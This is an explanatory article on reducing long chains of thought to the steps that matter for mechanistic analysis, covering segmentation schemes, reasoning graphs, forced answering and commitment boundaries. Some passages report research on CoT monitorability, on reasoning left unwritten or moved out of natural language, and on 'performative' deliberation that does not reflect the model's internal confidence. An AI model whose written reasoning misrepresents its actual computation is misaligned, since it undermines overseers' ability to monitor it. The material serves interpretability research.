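# Reducing long chains of thought to the steps that matter for mechanistic analysis

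## Why can a long chain of thought not be studied token by token?

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write this text at length, and the models fill pages with plans, calculations, second thoughts and checks for one hard problem. Researchers can use this text to study how the model reached its answer, but it is long, and many of its sentences may not have affected the answer. One line of research therefore tries to divide the text into steps, find the few that changed the answer, and examine what happens inside the network at those steps. A *trace* is one complete chain of thought, generated for one prompt. A *step* is the unit into which the analyst divides the trace, usually a sentence.

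### How a model produces a trace

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all the leading models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers, which every layer updates. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Much of a layer's computation handles each token separately, but attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a weight, then brings information from those tokens to the current one in proportion to the weights. After the final layer, the network converts the last token's activations into a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

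A sampling program generates text by drawing one token at random according to the network's probabilities, appending it, and running the network again on the longer text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes this loop as one very large circuit made of many copies of the same network in a row, with each copy's output feeding into all the later copies. A trace of 4,000 tokens takes 4,000 copies.

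Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior by linking that behavior to internal representations and circuits (*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, 2026). In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) observe that the traditional methods follow activations through the layers of one forward pass to one output. They judge this too fine-grained for models that take their own generated tokens as input.

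Existing studies reflect the difficulty of analyzing long chains of thought token by token. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another to see how the output changes. It patched only the final token, so it could not follow any effect through the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that circuit tracing, which maps the internal features behind a single output, is still labor-intensive and confined to individual examples. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) found that many recent interpretability papers leave anything longer than about 100 tokens to future work.

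### What goes wrong when the analysis is stretched over a whole trace

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why a long trace can't be explained by explaining each of its several thousand tokens separately: the computation is serially deep, random, discrete and non-differentiable, and nobody knows for sure which unit to analyze.

Serial depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another, even with unlimited parallel hardware. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count simple operations on at most two numbers, so adding up n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, because pairs can be added at the same time. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, they calculate that one forward pass over T tokens has a depth of at most 6,036 + 10 log₂ T, or 6,206 at the longest text the model accepts. The average trace in *Thought Anchors* takes 4,208 such passes, one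 per token, so a full explanation of one token would cover only one of them. The bound for the whole trace is about 26 million sequential operations.

Random sampling raises a different problem, which studying a single trace cannot solve. Bogdan and colleagues ran a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems. They picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Both traces came from the same weights and prompt and differed only because of the random draws. Someone who explained every forward pass in the incorrect trace would know why each token had its probability, but not at which point the correct answer stopped being likely. Finding that point requires sampling other continuations, called *rollouts*, from the model. *Resampling* means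 regenerating the trace many times from a chosen point to see how the outcomes vary. Macar and colleagues argue that researchers should study the distribution over possible traces. Estimating it takes a lot of compute; Bogdan and colleagues drew 100 rollouts for each sentence.

Another obstacle is that sampling blocks gradients, which many methods of attribution (assigning to each earlier token or step a share of the responsibility for a later output) depend on. A gradient measures how much an output would shift if some number earlier in the computation changed slightly. But a slight change in the probabilities either leaves the sampled token as it was or swaps it for another one. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, note that for this reason no gradient travels from the input of one forward pass back to the output of the previous one.

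An analyst can partly get around this by feeding the finished trace to the model in a single pass, which lets gradients flow back through attention to every earlier token. But this holds the text fixed, so the gradient captures an early sentence's direct effect on a late token and not the effect it had by causing the model to write the sentences in between. A trace in *Thought Anchors* shows how large this indirect effect can be. The model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it began converting the number to decimal instead in its thirteenth sentence. About thirty sentences of arithmetic followed and led to the correct answer, 19. Most of sentence 13's contribution went through those thirty sentences, so a gradient computed on the fixed text would miss it.

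Influence can also be spread across so many tokens that no single one shows much of it. Macar and colleagues gave a model prompts that contained a hint toward some answer, added increasingly long portions of the resulting traces to the same prompts without the hint, and measured how often the model still gave the hinted answer. The rate rose gradually, without a sudden jump at any point. One of the few visible differences was that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted traces. A method that scores tokens one at a time would give each token here a small score that would be hard to distinguish from noise. Rosser and colleagues raise a similar concern about attention, where meaningful signals become more diffuse as the text gets longer.

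All this makes a larger unit attractive, but researchers have to choose one. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning steps. Rosser and colleagues used blocks of 32 tokens, which suited their algorithm. Either choice leaves far fewer pairs to study. A trace of 4,208 tokens contains about 8.9 million pairs in which one token could influence itself or a later one, while a trace of 144 sentences contains 10,296 pairs of an earlier and a later sentence, few enough to plot on a page.

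### Why the text is part of the computation

When reasoning takes many dependent stages, the model's architecture prevents the text from being only a commentary on work done in the activations, so an interpretability researcher has reason to study the text as well as the activations.

If a network computes a useful result at layer 30 while processing one token, attention can carry that result to later tokens, but only into layer 31 and above. In a network with 34 layers, a computation can therefore pass through at most 34 layers in sequence, unless the model puts the result, or something that depends on it, into a token, which then enters the next forward pass as input. For this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the chain of thought as working memory and conclude that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through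 it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect the argument to complexity theory, which has long studied what circuits of limited depth can't compute. Under widely believed conjectures, an ordinary computer can solve some problems in a reasonable time that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve. One example is planning a course of action when its outcomes are uncertain. A model that has to solve such a problem in one forward pass should struggle however wide its layers are, and writing down intermediate results gives it the missing depth. These complexity results describe how difficulty grows with the size of the input, so they don't show that any particular question needs a trace.

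The argument also doesn't establish whether any particular sentence matters. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to write, and on the second kind the answer may depend little on the text. Even on hard tasks, the model may leave some of its reasoning unwritten. The length of a trace is also a poor measure of the work done. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested models on problems that should need very little computation and found that they often wrote extremely long traces, in many cases without reaching a solution. The trace as a whole can therefore be indispensable even when large parts of it contribute nothing to the answer, which makes selecting steps both worthwhile and hard.

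Newer architectures weaken the link between text and computation. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it emits a token, and *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that more loops can replace written reasoning tokens. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model used a version of this idea and that part of the model's reasoning was no longer in natural language.

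Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, thought this was overstated. Reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, but so does making a model bigger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* concludes from this that such models still need the written chain of thought for complex tasks. Its author worries more about later models with many more loops. Among open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of computation mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. For now the argument from working memory seems to hold, though models can do somewhat more hidden computation between tokens.

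### How long the traces are

The 20 traces in *Thought Anchors*, from a small model working on competition-style mathematics, averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence. Agents, which are models that act through software tools over many rounds, use far more. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that would take a skilled person a minute, millions on tasks that would take an hour, and billions on tasks that would take a week.

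The figure people usually quote for a single attempt is 100 million tokens. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a podcast episode with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, presents it as the length of one chain of thought. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives it as the limit on the total tokens Anthropic's model could use in one attempt at a simulated 32-stage attack on a corporate network, which AISI expects to take a person 20 hours. That limit does not measure how long the model's reasoning was.

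*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that runs of this size also relied on context compaction, which condenses earlier material so that the agent can continue. Later forward passes then process a condensed version of the early reasoning instead of the original text, so an analyst has to trace influence through the condensation as well. Schoen finds that reasoning-token budgets shrink with each new release, which creates some pressure toward shorter traces. Still, the traces that matter most for safety are likely to be much longer than the ones researchers have studied closely.

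Memory alone rules out the direct approach well before that point. One head's attention pattern is a square table with a row and a column for every token. At 100,000 tokens it has 10 billion entries, which take up 20 GB at two bytes each. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 8 heads each, so a single text produces 272 patterns, or 5.44 TB. Rosser and colleagues use the same example but report 3.84 TB, which corresponds to 192 patterns, and they state no assumption that would account for the difference. Leaving out the half of each table that is always empty, because no token attends to later ones, would not account for it either, since the total would then be 2.72 TB. The 5.44 TB and 3.84 TB figures both assume that every head attends to the whole text, but Gemma 3 restricts some of its layers to a sliding window of recent tokens.

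The memory needed to store attention weights for every pair of tokens grows with the square of the trace's length. A 4,208-token trace takes about 35 MB per attention head. The model in *Thought Anchors* has 48 layers of 40 heads, so the full set takes 68 GB. Rosser and colleagues built their Stream algorithm to store only the strongest links between tokens.

### Three things called pruning

Pruning a chain of thought for mechanistic analysis means selecting the sentences in an existing trace that justify the intensive work of looking inside the network. The analyst may delete or rewrite sentences to find out what they contributed, but only in copies of the trace, and the model stays unchanged. The word "prune" also has two other uses. Engineers prune a network when they delete some of its weights, the numbers fixed in training, to make it smaller or faster. Developers are also said to prune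 reasoning when they train a model to write less, for instance by penalizing length. This retraining changes the model under study and therefore its traces, and Korbak and colleagues warn that a length penalty might lead the model to skip reasoning steps that matter.

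## What should count as one step?

Researchers must divide a trace into steps before they can score the steps, and two ideas in the same step get the same score. *TRACES* (2026) finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. It lists several options: tokens, sentences, paragraphs, divisions based on the model's uncertainty, and divisions made by a prompted language model. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that few people have empirically tested the rules for dividing traces.

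### From single tokens to whole attempts

Treating each token as a step requires no extra rule for dividing the trace, because the model already processes and generates text as tokens. But this can split meaningful units, since a number such as 419,430 can take up several tokens. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) ranks tokens by two scores to compress traces. One measures how much the answer computation suffers when the token's internal contribution is missing from the full trace. The other measures how much the answer's likelihood changes when the token's internal state is copied into a run without any trace. Neither score was enough alone. Such a ranking helps researchers decide which tokens to keep. Researchers also examine single tokens to find forks, where one random draw sends the trace in a different direction. However, a high score for a token such as "so"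 or "4" explains little without the surrounding phrase.

Splitting a trace into fixed blocks of 32 tokens, the unit of the Stream algorithm, is just as mechanical. The average *Thought Anchors* trace would have 132 blocks, compared with 144 sentences. But the block boundaries don't depend on the content, so a block can cut an equation in half or join the end of one idea to the beginning of the next.

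Most researchers split chains of thought at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). Reasoning models insert these lines without being asked, and a program can easily find them. The resulting paragraphs often keep a short calculation together with the sentence that introduces it. But models also put blank lines inside code and between the lines of a derivation, so *Reasoning Jury* counts a blank line as a boundary only after end-of-sentence punctuation. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, require a period before the gap and a capital letter after it. To limit computation, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) merges neighboring paragraphs until at most 100 units remain, whether or not they belong together. A trace of 140 paragraphs, for example, becomes 60 single paragraphs and 40 pairs.

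A program can split text into sentences at closing punctuation, with exceptions for decimals and formulas. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences for their coherence and because they often coincide with the steps that a language model picks out of a trace. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) compared paragraphs with sentences by sorting segments according to the mental process they expressed. It found exactly one process in 82.2% of all paragraphs. In a random sample of 100 traces, the figure was 73.2% for paragraphs and 89.0% for sentences, but cutting by sentence also raised the number of units per trace from 111.7 to 182.3. The paper prefers paragraphs because they take less work to annotate. Using sentences adds even more work in causal tests. At the 100 rollouts per unit that Bogdan and colleagues used, sentences would require about 18,200 rollouts per trace, compared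 with 11,200 for paragraphs.

Even so, about one sentence in nine in that sample did not fit a single category. Lee and colleagues give the example of a sentence that states the value of x and then a plan to double-check it. They treat each sentence as one step by default but split it when its clauses do different jobs, such as stating an assumption and its consequence, or a result and a comment on it. An idea can also run over several sentences, which *TRACES* describes as normal in mathematics. *StepWiser* (2025) and *SafeRBench* (2025) therefore define a chunk as text that serves one objective, however many sentences that takes, and ends when the focus shifts.

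Dividing a trace by the purpose of each step usually requires another language model. *Reasoning Jury* warns that such a model can put the boundaries in different places on each run and can change the text it is dividing. Changed text is a serious problem for causal work because the analyst has to stop the original trace exactly at the boundary and resample from there. Lee and colleagues had this problem and also got segments of more than 10,000 characters. They now split the trace into paragraphs first, let the model subdivide them, and align any altered output with the original text.

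*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) splits traces at transition words, which avoids most of these calls to a language model. On 545 traces of one model answering science questions, 91.5% of the resulting units matched a segmentation by GPT-5 Mini, and nearly all the others needed to be split further. Each model needs its own word list, and the test did not cover code.

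*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest unit, the "sub-thought". A sub-thought has to make sense alone, run from an intention through a calculation to a conclusion, and propose an answer to the whole question, so an intermediate result can't be a unit of its own. The paper's analyzer, TRACE (unrelated to *TRACES*), uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to split the chain of thought. Gemini looks for pivot phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" at the start of each new sub-thought, and is instructed not to separate a plan from its execution or a conclusion from the calculation behind it. In a published example about a doctor's schedule, the first sub-thought spans six paragraphs. The sixth opens with "Wait" but stays in the same sub-thought because no answer had appeared before it.

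### One passage cut three ways

The following invented passage condenses the problem from *Thought Anchors* about the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666:

> Five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20 bits. But let me convert to decimal to be sure.
>
> In decimal the number is 419,430. That lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it takes 19 bits.

| Cut | Number of units | What shares a unit with the decision to convert |
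|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4 | Nothing |
| Paragraphs | 2 | The wrong answer, 20 |
| Sub-thoughts | 2 | The conversion and the right answer, 19 |

In the real trace, the decision to convert turned the model toward 19. If each sentence counts as one step, an analyst can identify "But let me convert to decimal to be sure" as the step that matters and know where to look inside the network.

If each paragraph counts as one step, the first paragraph gets the credit. But it also contains the claim that the answer is 20, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Replacing the paragraph removes that claim along with the text that pushes toward the right answer, so the score combines both effects. The second paragraph may score low even though it contains all the successful arithmetic, because once the plan to convert is in the text, the model will usually carry it out.

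Scoring each sub-thought as one step shows that the second attempt matters and the first does not help, which is correct but unsurprising. The score cannot separate choosing the method from carrying it out.

Sentences work best as steps here partly by luck. If the model had put a comma after "20 bits" instead of a period, the decision and the wrong answer would have been in the same sentence, and only splitting by clause would have separated them.

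### Eight functions of a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues sorted their sentences into eight categories by function, adapting an earlier scheme by Constantin Venhoff and others. Their examples come from a problem about the area of a circle.

| Category | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | "I need to find the area of a circle with radius 5 cm." | 2.4% |
| Plan generation | "I'll solve this by applying the area formula." | 15.5% |
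| Fact retrieval | "The formula for the area of a circle is A = πr²." | 20.1% |
| Active computation | "Substituting r = 5: A = π × 5² = 25π." | 32.7% |
| Uncertainty management | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier. Let me reconsider" | 14.0% |
| Result consolidation | "So the area is 25π square cm" | Part of the remaining 14.6% |
| Self-checking | "Let me verify: πr² = π × 5² = 25π. Correct." | Part of the remaining 14.6% |
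| Final answer emission | "Therefore, the answer is" | 0.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the labels. Its prompt allowed several labels per sentence, but the analysis uses one category per sentence. The shares come from the same 20 mathematics traces, so they may well differ in other subjects.

The categories do not always fit a single sentence. The examples for uncertainty management and self-checking are each two sentences long, and the self-checking one contains a plan, a calculation and a verdict. Lee and colleagues object that self-checking describes a whole stretch of a trace. Bogdan and colleagues label a calculation inside that stretch "self-checking", while Lee and colleagues' scheme would class it as reasoning.

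It is unclear how well people would agree on the eight labels. Lee and colleagues mark this scheme as checked by several human annotators in their table of earlier schemes, but they write in the text that none of the earlier schemes was checked this way.

Bogdan and colleagues trained a small classifier to recover the labels from the model's last-layer activations, averaged over each sentence. It scored 0.71 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts rare categories as heavily as common ones. The labels therefore correspond to something the network represents, but that may be little more than wording, because activations also encode the words themselves, and a phrase like "Wait" or "Let me verify" reveals the category.

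### Turning the steps into a graph

A list of labeled steps does not show which steps depend on which. Several groups therefore draw the trace as a graph, with steps as nodes and dependencies as edges. *Thought Anchors* already prompted GPT-4o to identify the earlier sentences that each sentence uses. The edges in such graphs record what a reader of the text takes to be a dependency, and Lee and colleagues found that their edges often disagreed with causal scores.

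Lee and colleagues' scheme, ReasoningFlow, has the most detailed labels. Each node is a sentence or part of one, labeled as planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection or conclusion. Edges have fourteen possible labels, including ones for inferring a result from a premise, executing a plan, starting a check, backtracking and contradicting an earlier claim. Edges run only from earlier to later nodes, and those into a node should come from the smallest set of earlier nodes that a reader needs to judge it.

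Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people working independently on each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.885 for node labels and 0.919 for edges, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and values above 0.8 are commonly treated as reliable. But one of the researchers had already divided the traces into steps, and both annotators worked from the same division, so the figures measure agreement on what a given step does, not on where steps begin and end.

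Gemini models then annotated 1,260 traces containing 247,700 steps, for about $2 per trace. Compared with the human annotations, the best model for each task scored an F1 of 0.865 on node labels but only 0.646 on edges. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels that are found. The edge score rose to 0.869 when a person corrected the models' output instead of starting from scratch, though someone editing an existing graph may leave doubtful edges in place.

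The models also divided the text differently from people. Almost all the disagreements arose because one side split a sentence that the other left whole, and the models made the finer division in 64% of them. Lee and colleagues inspected the graphs and judged that these differences did not change their overall shape.

An analyst can get a first shortlist from such a graph without any resampling by following the edges back from the final answer and setting aside the steps they don't reach. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no path to the final answer. Lee and colleagues checked 30 of these by hand and found that only 10% lacked a path because the graph was missing an edge. Most of the others were part of approaches the model had abandoned or were mistakes it had corrected. But an abandoned approach may have led the model to try the one that worked, so a step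 outside the final argument can matter causally.

*Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger steps. It splits each trace at blank lines, then has DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, merge neighboring paragraphs into steps. The model produces several versions, and a formula selects the best one based on similar content within a step, different content in adjacent steps, and an average step length close to a target. The target length is set so that the number of steps is about the square root of the number of paragraphs, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 30, so 100 paragraphs should become about 10 steps. The average number of steps per trace ranged from 8.6 to 19.0.

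For the edges, DeepSeek-V3 labels every pair of steps as supporting, contradicting or independent, again many times over. The confidence in an edge from step i to step j is

w(i, j) = p(support) − p(contradict),

where each p is the share of runs that gave that label. The graph shows support if w is at least 0.4 and contradiction if it is −0.3 or lower. Sampling continues until the standard error for every pair is at most 0.05 or the runs reach a cap. A pair that comes out as supporting half the time and independent the other half would need 100 runs.

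Xiong and colleagues report no comparison with human annotators. Repetition shows only how consistent DeepSeek-V3 is with itself, so a mistake it makes every time would look like certainty. The segmentation also affects their results. They found a correlation of 0.68 between graph density and accuracy, but density is the number of edges divided by the number of possible ordered pairs of steps, and merging two steps changes both.

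In the progression graphs that Zhang and colleagues draw with TRACE, each node after the starting point is a distinct answer that the model proposed. Each edge shows whether a sub-thought verifies or corrects the one just before it, or backtracks to an earlier one. Verifying an answer without changing it produces a loop. Gemini 2.5 Pro labels these relations in the same pass in which it cuts the trace into sub-thoughts, with the correct answer in its prompt, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how well these labels agree with human annotations either. The graphs suit their question, which is when a model should have stopped, and can be merged across problems to look for common patterns. They are a poor guide to which step produced an answer, because sub-thoughts that give the same answer share a node. For example, all four sub-thoughts in the trace about the doctor's schedule give the answer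 as one hour, so its graph has only one answer node.

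## When has the model settled on its answer?

Once an analyst has cut a trace into steps, the simplest way to shorten it is to set aside everything after the model's answer stops changing. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer.

### Forcing an answer early

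The usual way to find when the model has settled on its answer is forced answering. The analyst stops the trace after a step, adds the start of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records what the model writes next. Repeating this after every step produces a sequence of provisional answers.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the method on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model whose chains averaged only four sentences. They cut each chain after every sentence and measured how often the early answer matched the one from the complete chain. They then plotted that share against the position of the cut. A larger area above the curve means that the answer depended more on later text. The area was 0.44 for algebra word problems and 0.02 for easy school science. The size of the area had little relation to how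 much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a test of logic questions, the area was 0.26, the second highest of eight tests, but writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point.

For the much longer traces in *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues forced 100 answers at each sentence, which gives a distribution of answers at every position. A sentence's score is the KL divergence between the distributions just before and just after it:

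D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)],

where P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of answer a in the two distributions. Suppose 80% of the forced answers are 20 and 20% are 19, and one sentence reverses these shares. Its score is 0.6 × ln 4, or about 0.83. A sentence that reversed them back would score the same, so the score shows how far the answers moved but not whether they improved. An average trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 forced answers, but each is only a few tokens long.

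Active computation scored highest by this measure, which makes sense because a forced answer can only improve once the model has the numbers it needs. A plan to calculate something barely changes the forced answer until the model carries it out, so forced answering misses the decision to convert 66666 to decimal.

Provisional answers also often change only briefly. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and found that many changes reversed within three sentences. They therefore count a new answer only after it has held for a set number of consecutive sentences. On problems with numerical answers, this reduced the average number of changes counted per trace from 7.15 to 1.64 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

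The headline figure, that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, is an average over very different tasks. Without the smoothing, the answer changed at least once in about 81% of the numerical problems and in 2% of the tasks where the model chose a software tool. On harder benchmarks, models still wrote 32–67% of their reasoning tokens after the last change.

### The commitment boundary

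In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for a single sentence at which the model settles on its answer. They tested three open models on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). After each sentence i, they forced the model to answer and recorded its confidence pᵢ, the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

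Confidence usually rises abruptly. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest increase in a trace was 4.6 times the second largest (median over 3,119 traces), and most confidence values were close to either the level without reasoning or the level after the full trace. After the rise, confidence stayed above the midpoint between those two levels in every trace, for all the models and datasets.

These results cover only selected traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. They also dropped traces where different answers began with the same token, such as 49 and 420, which can both start with "4". This last problem affected about 9% of traces overall but more than half of Gemma's on AIME 2025. The paper also defines pᵢ inconsistently, in one place as the probability of the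 most likely first token, whichever answer it begins, and in another as the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the first definition, the largest rise in pᵢ could mark a confident wrong guess.

The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma-4-26B reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%. Many traces moved directly from no confident answer to the final one. Others passed through confident wrong guesses, and on MATH-500 these traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for the direct ones. These wrong guesses also tended to recur when gpt-oss-20b attempted the same problem again.

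Forcing an answer after every sentence is too slow for use while a model is running, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to find the boundary from activations. Such a probe takes the activations at the end of each recent sentence, learns how much weight to give them, and classifies the current position as having no guess, an intermediate guess or the final answer. They trained the probes on half of the MATH-500 questions, with labels from forced answering, and stopped the reasoning after two consecutive "final answer" predictions. On other MATH-500 questions the results were:

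| Model | Fired too early | Never fired | Fired exactly at the boundary | Median reasoning saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 16% | 25% | 15% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0% | 4% | 48% |

The often-quoted cut of up to 55% is Gemma's median on one dataset, from a probe that missed a quarter of the boundaries. Qwen3-14B matched it on one of the other three datasets. Stopping early also loses some accuracy. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first "final answer" prediction saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy, while waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% even though stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens. A program can use the probes to decide roughly when to stop, but the probes rarely identify the exact sentence that an interpretability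 researcher would want to examine.

### Recall questions and multi-step problems

How early a model settles also depends on whether it needs to work anything out. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final multiple-choice answer from part of its trace: an attention probe on the activations, forced answering, and a monitor, which was a separate language model that read only the text. The comparison used the large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and on GPQA-Diamond.

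On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers could predict the final answer from the start, long before the monitor could. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in writing without indicating that it is already confident. In one trace about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was above 90% before the reasoning began, yet the model went through all four options three times.

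To measure this, they compared how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over each 5% of the trace. The average difference for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227. A value near zero means the two accuracies rose at similar rates, but the probe could still be more accurate throughout. The monitor was also told to answer "N/A" until the text leaned toward an option, which may account for some of its lag.

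Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the difficulty of the task, which seems to conflict with these results. But they had removed the questions that a model could answer without reasoning, where Boppana and colleagues would expect the most performative text. Easy tasks also include some that the model still has to work through. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two small Qwen models on grade-school arithmetic. After the first step, the models could correctly answer fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

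Words such as "Wait" don't reliably show whether the model has settled on its answer. In DeepSeek-R1's recall traces, Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, realizations and backtracking were less than half as frequent per step when the probe's confidence was high throughout. But within a trace, Scalena and colleagues found similar rates of such wording before and after the boundary. A trace with many reconsiderations probably involved some real uncertainty, but an individual "Wait" may come well after the model has settled.

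### Choosing where to stop

Researchers use several stopping rules, which can cut the same trace in different places. Suppose a problem's correct answer is 19, and the forced answers after seven successive sentences are 20, 20, 19, 20, 19, 19 and 19.

| Rule | Where it stops |
|---|---|
| Two forced answers in a row agree | Sentence 2, with the wrong answer |
| The first forced answer is correct | Sentence 3 |
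| The forced answer changes for the last time | Sentence 5 |
| A new answer holds for three sentences | Sentence 7 |

Agreement between consecutive answers is the riskiest of these rules. When Min and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-30B, average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%, and the model solved no AIME problems. Their own method waits until the forced answers are confident as well as consistent and the text starts to repeat earlier reasoning. It reached 82.5% accuracy and used 28.2% fewer tokens. An analyst with a finished trace has an easier job because the later forced answers show whether an early agreement lasted.

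*Drop the Act* (2026) stops at the first correct forced answer. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, use a stricter rule, the shortest sufficient prefix. This is the shortest opening part of the trace from which at least four of five sampled answers are correct, provided the model also assigns the text a reasonably high probability. They first remove any sentence that is enough to produce the answer by itself, such as "So the answer is −21", because the model could copy the answer from it. They then look for a smaller core within the prefix, and the rule suits that search because it leaves one route to the answer and removes later repetitions of it. But the rule requires the correct answer, so it can't find where a model settled on a wrong answer.

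When the model answers incorrectly, an analyst can track its final answer instead. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) scores the options in multiple-choice questions about images at five evenly spaced points in the reasoning trace, and looks for the first point from which the model's wrong answer stays in the lead. In one case, the correct option was slightly ahead before any reasoning, but the wrong one took the lead within the first quarter of the trace and kept it.

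Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue from each sentence instead of forcing an answer, and disregard the part of the trace where more than 98% of these rollouts reach the same answer. This rule can stop earlier than any rule based on correct forced answers, because the rollouts can agree on an answer before the model is able to state it. If sentence 2 in the example contained a plan that nearly always leads to 19, almost all the rollouts from there would reach 19, even though a forced answer would still be 20.

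### Whether the later steps do anything

If the stopping point is defined as the last change of answer, no later step can have changed the answer, so the absence of changes does not show that the later steps are useless. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps that came after the model had committed to an answer, in 314 traces. The answer never changed, and 90.1% of the steps moved its probability by less than 0.001. The paper takes this as evidence against real checking, because real checks would sometimes lead to a revision. But a successful check leaves the answer unchanged, and traces chosen because the model had settled will contain few failed checks.

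Tails that start at the first proposed answer are a fairer test, since the answer can still change. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that the text after this point took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5%. Most of it confirmed the existing answer. Checking can still matter a great deal at particular steps. Lee and colleagues found that when a model explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. But Min and colleagues found that models occasionally abandoned a correct answer late in the trace.

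Scalena and colleagues tested the tail by changing some of its numbers by up to five in either direction. With 20% of the numbers altered, gpt-oss-20b still gave its original answer in 95% of runs on AIME 2025. When they removed the tail and altered the same share of numbers before the boundary, it did so in only 61% of runs. This supports the boundary, but the comparison is uneven because the model could still read the intact earlier work when the changes were in the tail. The model does not ignore the tail, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. One likely reason is that the tail restates the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models given a finished chain tend to copy the answer written in it instead of following the reasoning again.

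The tail can also serve purposes that a test of the final answer doesn't measure. Scalena and colleagues suggest that it might adjust the model's confidence or support later turns of a conversation. It can also help a reader by making the reasoning more complete. Min and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning left after early stopping, and one method that relied on stable answers lowered the completeness score from 67.6 to 57.2 out of 100.

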